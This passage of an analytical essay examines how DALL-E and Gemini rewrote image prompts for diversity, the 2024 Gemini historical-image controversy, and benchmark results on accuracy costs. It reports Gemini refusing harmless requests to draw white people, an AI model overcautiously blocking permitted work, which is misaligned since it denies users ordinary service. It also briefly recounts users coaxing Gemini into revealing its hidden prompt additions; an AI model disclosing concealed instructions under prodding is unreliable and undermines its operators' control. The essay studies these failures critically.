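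Sathe and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because they used the API too. The difference may come from their wording. "A human subject" followed by an occupation and an action describes a person more fully than "a CEO", and GPT-4 may have kept the neutral phrase instead of choosing a gender. They also used a different set of jobs, including aircraft mechanics and artillery crews, and may have generated their pictures earlier. Choosing between these explanations would require the revised prompts.

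None of these tests isolates the effect of the rewriting, because none compares the same requests with and without it. Peinl made that comparison for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but DALL-E 3 may respond differently to the same words. Baum and Villasenor came closest for DALL-E 3, because the rewritten captions in their test left race and gender open. But the rewriting also added details such as a tailored suit and an office with a view of the skyline, which may partly explain why the images showed white men.

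Researchers could have used Microsoft's wording for requesting unmodified prompts as a rough control, and checked the revised prompts to see when it failed. It is now largely too late for that comparison. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a newer image generator built into the language model itself, and according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, DALL-E 3 was retired from Microsoft's cloud on 4 March 2026.

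## Gemini in 2024: the same method applied to historical subjects

In early February 2024 Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* traces the complaints back to 9 February, when a Reddit user asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got one who looked Indian. Over the next two weeks users posted Gemini's pictures of non-white popes, soldiers of Oliver Cromwell and couples in 1820s Germany, and one post about a pope drew 18 million views. Fortune (2024) also reports a Black George Washington and racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army. Gemini also refused many requests for white people. Google paused all pictures of people on 22 February, and chief executive Sundar Pichai called some of the responses "completely unacceptable". Pictures of people began to return only after 28 August, the date of Axios'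 *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024).

### Google's explanation

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He explained that Gemini's image feature ran on Google's Imagen 2 model, and that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

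The first fault accounts for the popes and the soldiers, but the second explains the refusals less fully. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that Gemini declined to draw a white family on the ground that it couldn't "specify ethnicity or race", but produced images celebrating Native Americans and Asians. A model that was simply too cautious about race should have refused those as well. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, which may well be true, but he didn't explain why the refusals mostly affected one. Perhaps the system treated the word "white" as a sign of a racist request.

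Google may have known about some of this beforehand. Android Authority reports that employees who tested the unfiltered image generator found serious problems and asked for more time. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana cites anonymous insiders who say colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. Solana's outlet, Pirate Wires, was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, so the second report deserves more caution.

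### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

Raghavan did not mention rewriting users' prompts. "Tuned" could refer to further training of a model or to edited instructions, and OpenAI had used the same word for changes to DALL-E 3's system prompt. Most people nevertheless concluded that Gemini was adding ethnicities to what users typed. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* notes, however, that nobody outside Google knew this for certain.

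The earliest evidence came about two weeks before the pause, when Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, published a way to make Gemini reveal its image instructions. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports his finding that Google explicitly added ethnicities to prompts, but doesn't reproduce the text. According to The Daily Wire, an engineer called Alex Younger asked Gemini for leprechauns and then asked whether anything else had gone into the prompt. After some prodding, Gemini listed words such as "diverse", "inclusive", "South Asian" and "non-binary".

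Younger's result is weak evidence, because a language model questioned repeatedly will often give the answer that seems expected. Users also reported that the sign test, which had exposed the words added to DALL-E 2 prompts, worked on Gemini, but those reports circulated second-hand.

A better clue comes from a failed request for a picture of the founders of the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini refused to draw them but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user mentioned neither in the visible request. Gemini would be expected to respond this way if the software had added words about ethnicity and gender and the language model couldn't tell them from the user's own, but the user could also have mentioned them earlier in the conversation.

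There is also some evidence that the source was a step between the user and Imagen 2, not the image model itself. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, drew historically plausible people in response to similar requests for people from medieval England. This was one journalist's informal trial, with no counts.

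According to Solana's insiders, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model that only rewrote prompts. They say Google trained this smaller model on examples written by a third language model, which had been given several pages of diversity instructions. "Show me an auto mechanic" became several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman with a wrench.

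If this is right, Google's word "tuned" and the users' theory of prompt rewriting describe the same thing, since Google had tuned a model to rewrite prompts. It might also help explain why the pause lasted six months. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) suggested that Google could edit its instructions to exclude historical subjects. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but changing behavior trained into a model's weights takes new examples and more training. Google has not confirmed any of this. Prompt rewriting is the most likely explanation for Gemini's pictures, but its details remain unknown.

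### The three systems compared

The DALL-E 3 column describes ChatGPT in late 2023, when its instructions still included the diversity rule.

| | DALL-E 2 (2022) | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (2023) | Gemini (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rewrites the prompt | Software that inserts words; design unknown | GPT-4, under a system prompt | Probably a language model; unconfirmed |
| Trigger | A person with no stated race or gender, according to OpenAI | Every image request; the diversity rule covers each person | Unknown; apparently almost any request for people |
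| Target distribution | World population; exact weights unknown | October: "grounded in reality". December: equal odds for descent, none stated for gender | "A range of people"; proportions unknown |
| What the user can see | The picture only | The rewritten caption, after a click | The picture, sometimes introduced with the word "diverse" |
| Exception for explicit requests | Yes, but users reported failures | Unknown for race; fictional characters keep their origins | Intended, but unreliable |
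| Exception for historical requests | Unknown | None in the October text | Intended, but missing or ineffective |
| Typical failure | Added words appear on signs | Over-grounding, such as humans among potato people | Wrong race in historical scenes; refusals to draw white people |

In December 2023, Ars Technica had noticed Meta's image generator using what looked like the same method as Gemini.

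### Measuring the cost to historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how often a diversity instruction makes a historical scene inaccurate, which viral pictures can't show. They wanted to test Gemini, but Google had switched the feature off, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

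DoFaiR contains 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs a historical event with a group of participants and records which races or genders took part and which predominated. GPT-4o proposed the events and then filled in the answers from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the answers correct.

For each case, Wan and colleagues asked for a picture of "the representative people" among the participants, then repeated the request with one of two additions. In the shorter one, they asked for people "from diverse racial groups". They adapted the longer one from Bansal and colleagues' 2022 experiment. It began "if all individuals can be" and ended with a phrase about race or skin colour. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups.

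The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race, with the shorter addition first in each pair. The last column shows the published diversity score converted into a number of racial groups.

| Text sent to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy, dominant race | Accuracy, races present | Racial groups above the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a diversity sentence | 72.3% / 72.2% | 56.6% / 56.4% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
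| …and "Think step by step" | 77.9% / 79.1% | 64.8% / 62.9% | 1.5 / 1.6 |
| …and facts recalled by a language model | 80.0% / 77.1% | 66.1% / 60.9% | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| …and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2% / 81.1% | 68.6% / 69.5% | 1.0 / 1.0 |

A fall from 77% to 72% sounds small, but the scale is misleading. The score is not the share of pictures with the right majority. For each picture, Wan and colleagues label all seven racial groups as dominant or not dominant, and count how many labels match the historical record. A picture that is mostly East Asian when it should be mostly White gets two labels wrong and five right, so it scores

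5/7 ≈ 71%.

No picture can score lower than that unless groups tie for dominance in the picture or the record. A drop to 72% is therefore most of the possible drop. It also means the plain requests did badly.

Wan and colleagues' headline figure exaggerates in the other direction. They report that the diversity sentences increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 182% on average, but the increases for race were 50% and 63%. The average is high because the gender score more than quadrupled from a very low starting point. One of the two gender rows for DALL-E 3 also repeats all four of Stable Diffusion's figures exactly, which looks like a copying error, so the race results are safer to use.

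Supplying historical facts before DALL-E 3 drew the picture mostly restored accuracy. With facts retrieved from Wikipedia, both accuracy scores rose above those for the plain request. Facts recalled by a language model worked less well with the longer sentence, where accuracy on the races present stayed about four points below the plain request. Wan and colleagues prefer supplying facts to asking a language model to "think step by step", and they give an example of step-by-step reasoning failing. In their figures, though, it restored accuracy on the dominant race about as well as supplying facts did. Retrieved facts were more clearly better at keeping out races that weren't there, but this comparison somewhat favours retrieval because the facts came from Wikipedia through the same search process that had produced the answers.

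DoFaiR shows that a blanket request for diversity can damage historical accuracy and that a rewriter with the relevant facts can limit the damage. It doesn't test OpenAI's or Google's actual rules. The researchers wrote the added sentences themselves, and these sentences explicitly asked for diversity, even in scenes where it made no sense. OpenAI's API also had GPT-4 revise every DALL-E 3 prompt, including the plain requests. Some of the 1.3 surplus racial groups in the pictures from plain requests may have come from that revision, and others from the classifier's mistakes. Stable Diffusion, which had no rewriter, scored a similar 78.2% on the dominant race, so OpenAI's rewriting probably wasn't the main reason for the low baseline.

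Stable Diffusion's scores also fell less when Wan and colleagues added the sentences, to 77.4% and 76.1%, because a model that follows instructions loosely is less affected by bad ones.

### Why OpenAI's systems caused less outcry

OpenAI had been rewriting prompts for diversity since 2022. Casey Newton recalls in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that he noticed DALL-E 3 doing this when it launched. The practice caused OpenAI far less trouble than it caused Google.

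One possible reason is that OpenAI's methods applied to fewer kinds of prompts. This fits DALL-E 2, but DALL-E 3's rule covered every person in a picture, including a medieval king.

Removing names and titles from prompts probably prevented some embarrassing images. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had tried to block all images of public figures in the DALL-E series, and a prompt changed from "Pope" to "religious figure" is less likely to produce an obviously wrong pope. But Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid real people, and users still got a Black George Washington. Removing names also doesn't help with Vikings or German soldiers of 1943, because users can request them without naming anyone.

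Written exceptions for historical subjects have the least support. Ars Technica says OpenAI refined its system prompts until they mostly avoided Gemini's problem, but it cites no test. The October 2023 instructions had no exception for history, though the requirement that choices be "grounded in reality" may have made GPT-4 less likely to describe a Viking as Asian. DALL-E 3 itself could make the same error. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, it drew racially diverse Founding Fathers after they added a sentence about diversity to the prompt.

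Ars Technica's other explanation is that OpenAI was a relatively small company in 2022 and few people were paying attention to it. This is convincing for DALL-E 2, whose users did complain on a forum about an Italian Mario. It is less convincing for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released inside ChatGPT, by then one of the world's best-known products.

Timing matters most for DALL-E 3, because OpenAI had already removed the diversity rule from ChatGPT's instructions by January 2024. When the Reddit user who wanted a Scandinavian woman tried the same prompt on DALL-E, it drew a white woman. People who compared the two products that February were probably comparing Gemini's rewriting with a version of ChatGPT that was no longer instructed to diversify the people in its images.

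OpenAI's later figures are consistent with this. In March 2025 OpenAI published a test of prompts such as "a doctor", in which 86% of DALL-E 3's pictures of individuals showed men and 90% showed White people. In a second test, of subjects with a known demographic makeup such as "the founding fathers", DALL-E 3 matched expectations 92% of the time, though a model that draws White men by default would get the Founding Fathers right without using any historical information.

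Gemini's refusals also set it apart, as there is no sign of a comparable pattern in OpenAI's products. A chatbot that celebrated every group except one seemed to be following a policy, whereas an image of a Black pope looked like a blunder. Critics such as Elon Musk treated the refusals as policy, while Newton thought they were a bug.

So the evidence favours low public attention in 2022 and, for DALL-E 3, the early removal of the rule and the absence of one-sided refusals. But it doesn't include a test of ChatGPT's historical pictures from late 2023, when the rule was in force, so it's possible that DALL-E 3 made many of Gemini's mistakes and that few people asked it for historical subjects such as Vikings.

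Critics drew different lessons about Google's priorities. An essay in Time blamed organisations that "treat all use cases as one use case" and suspected that the people best at foreseeing different uses had too little power. Dave Willner, formerly OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in time. One of Solana's insiders said diversity work took "probably half of our engineering hours". These accounts can all be true, since a team can put a lot of time into adding diversity without spending much of it on deciding which prompts should be left unchanged.

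### Later models

Google brought back pictures of people with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and adversarial testing. It didn't disclose whether it still rewrote prompts for diversity. Google later wrote in a statement of principles that "Gemini is what you make it," which puts the responsibility on users.

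For GPT-4o's built-in image generator, which replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI proposed putting more diverse examples into the later stages of training. It didn't mention adding words to prompts. In the same tests, 79% of the individuals GPT-4o generated were men and 67% were White, which was still skewed but less so than DALL-E 3's results. GPT-4o also did better on subjects with a known demographic makeup, at 97%. It is hard to get both improvements from a rule that diversifies everyone, so they suggest that a model can learn when variety is appropriate. However, OpenAI designed both tests itself and didn't publish the number of prompts.

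OpenAI also said it eventually aimed to match vague prompts to the user's location. According to McKay, Adobe was already doing this in early 2024, and users could override it by naming an ethnicity.

The next independent results were much less encouraging. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four phrases, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", for a total of 3,200. Software classified 96% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97% of those in GPT's as White. It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black.

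Women made up 94% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 29% of those in GPT's. GPT's figure depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Men appeared in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but 28% of its pictures of "someone".

The race figures probably overstate the uniformity. Balestrio measured skin tone separately and found a fair number of medium tones among the people in Gemini's images, so the race classifier may have labelled some ambiguous faces as White. Makeup and warm lighting could also have darkened the measured tones. But such errors can't plausibly hide a working diversity rule, because a rule that added races in proportion to the world's population, or in equal shares, would have made White people a minority.

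Balestrio generated the pictures through developer APIs, Google's for Gemini and Microsoft's for GPT. Given DALL-E 2's history, the consumer apps may not behave the same way. Finding out would require running Balestrio's four prompts in ChatGPT and the Gemini app.

Neither company currently documents rewriting for diversity. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, covers violence, deepfakes and biological risks, but neither it nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has a section on demographic bias. Rewriting for other purposes continues. In Images 2.0's "thinking" mode, a language model expands a basic prompt, searching the web if necessary, and may well determine a person's race or gender in the process. Google's lack of documentation is harder to interpret, because the company never documented Gemini's 2024 rewriting either.
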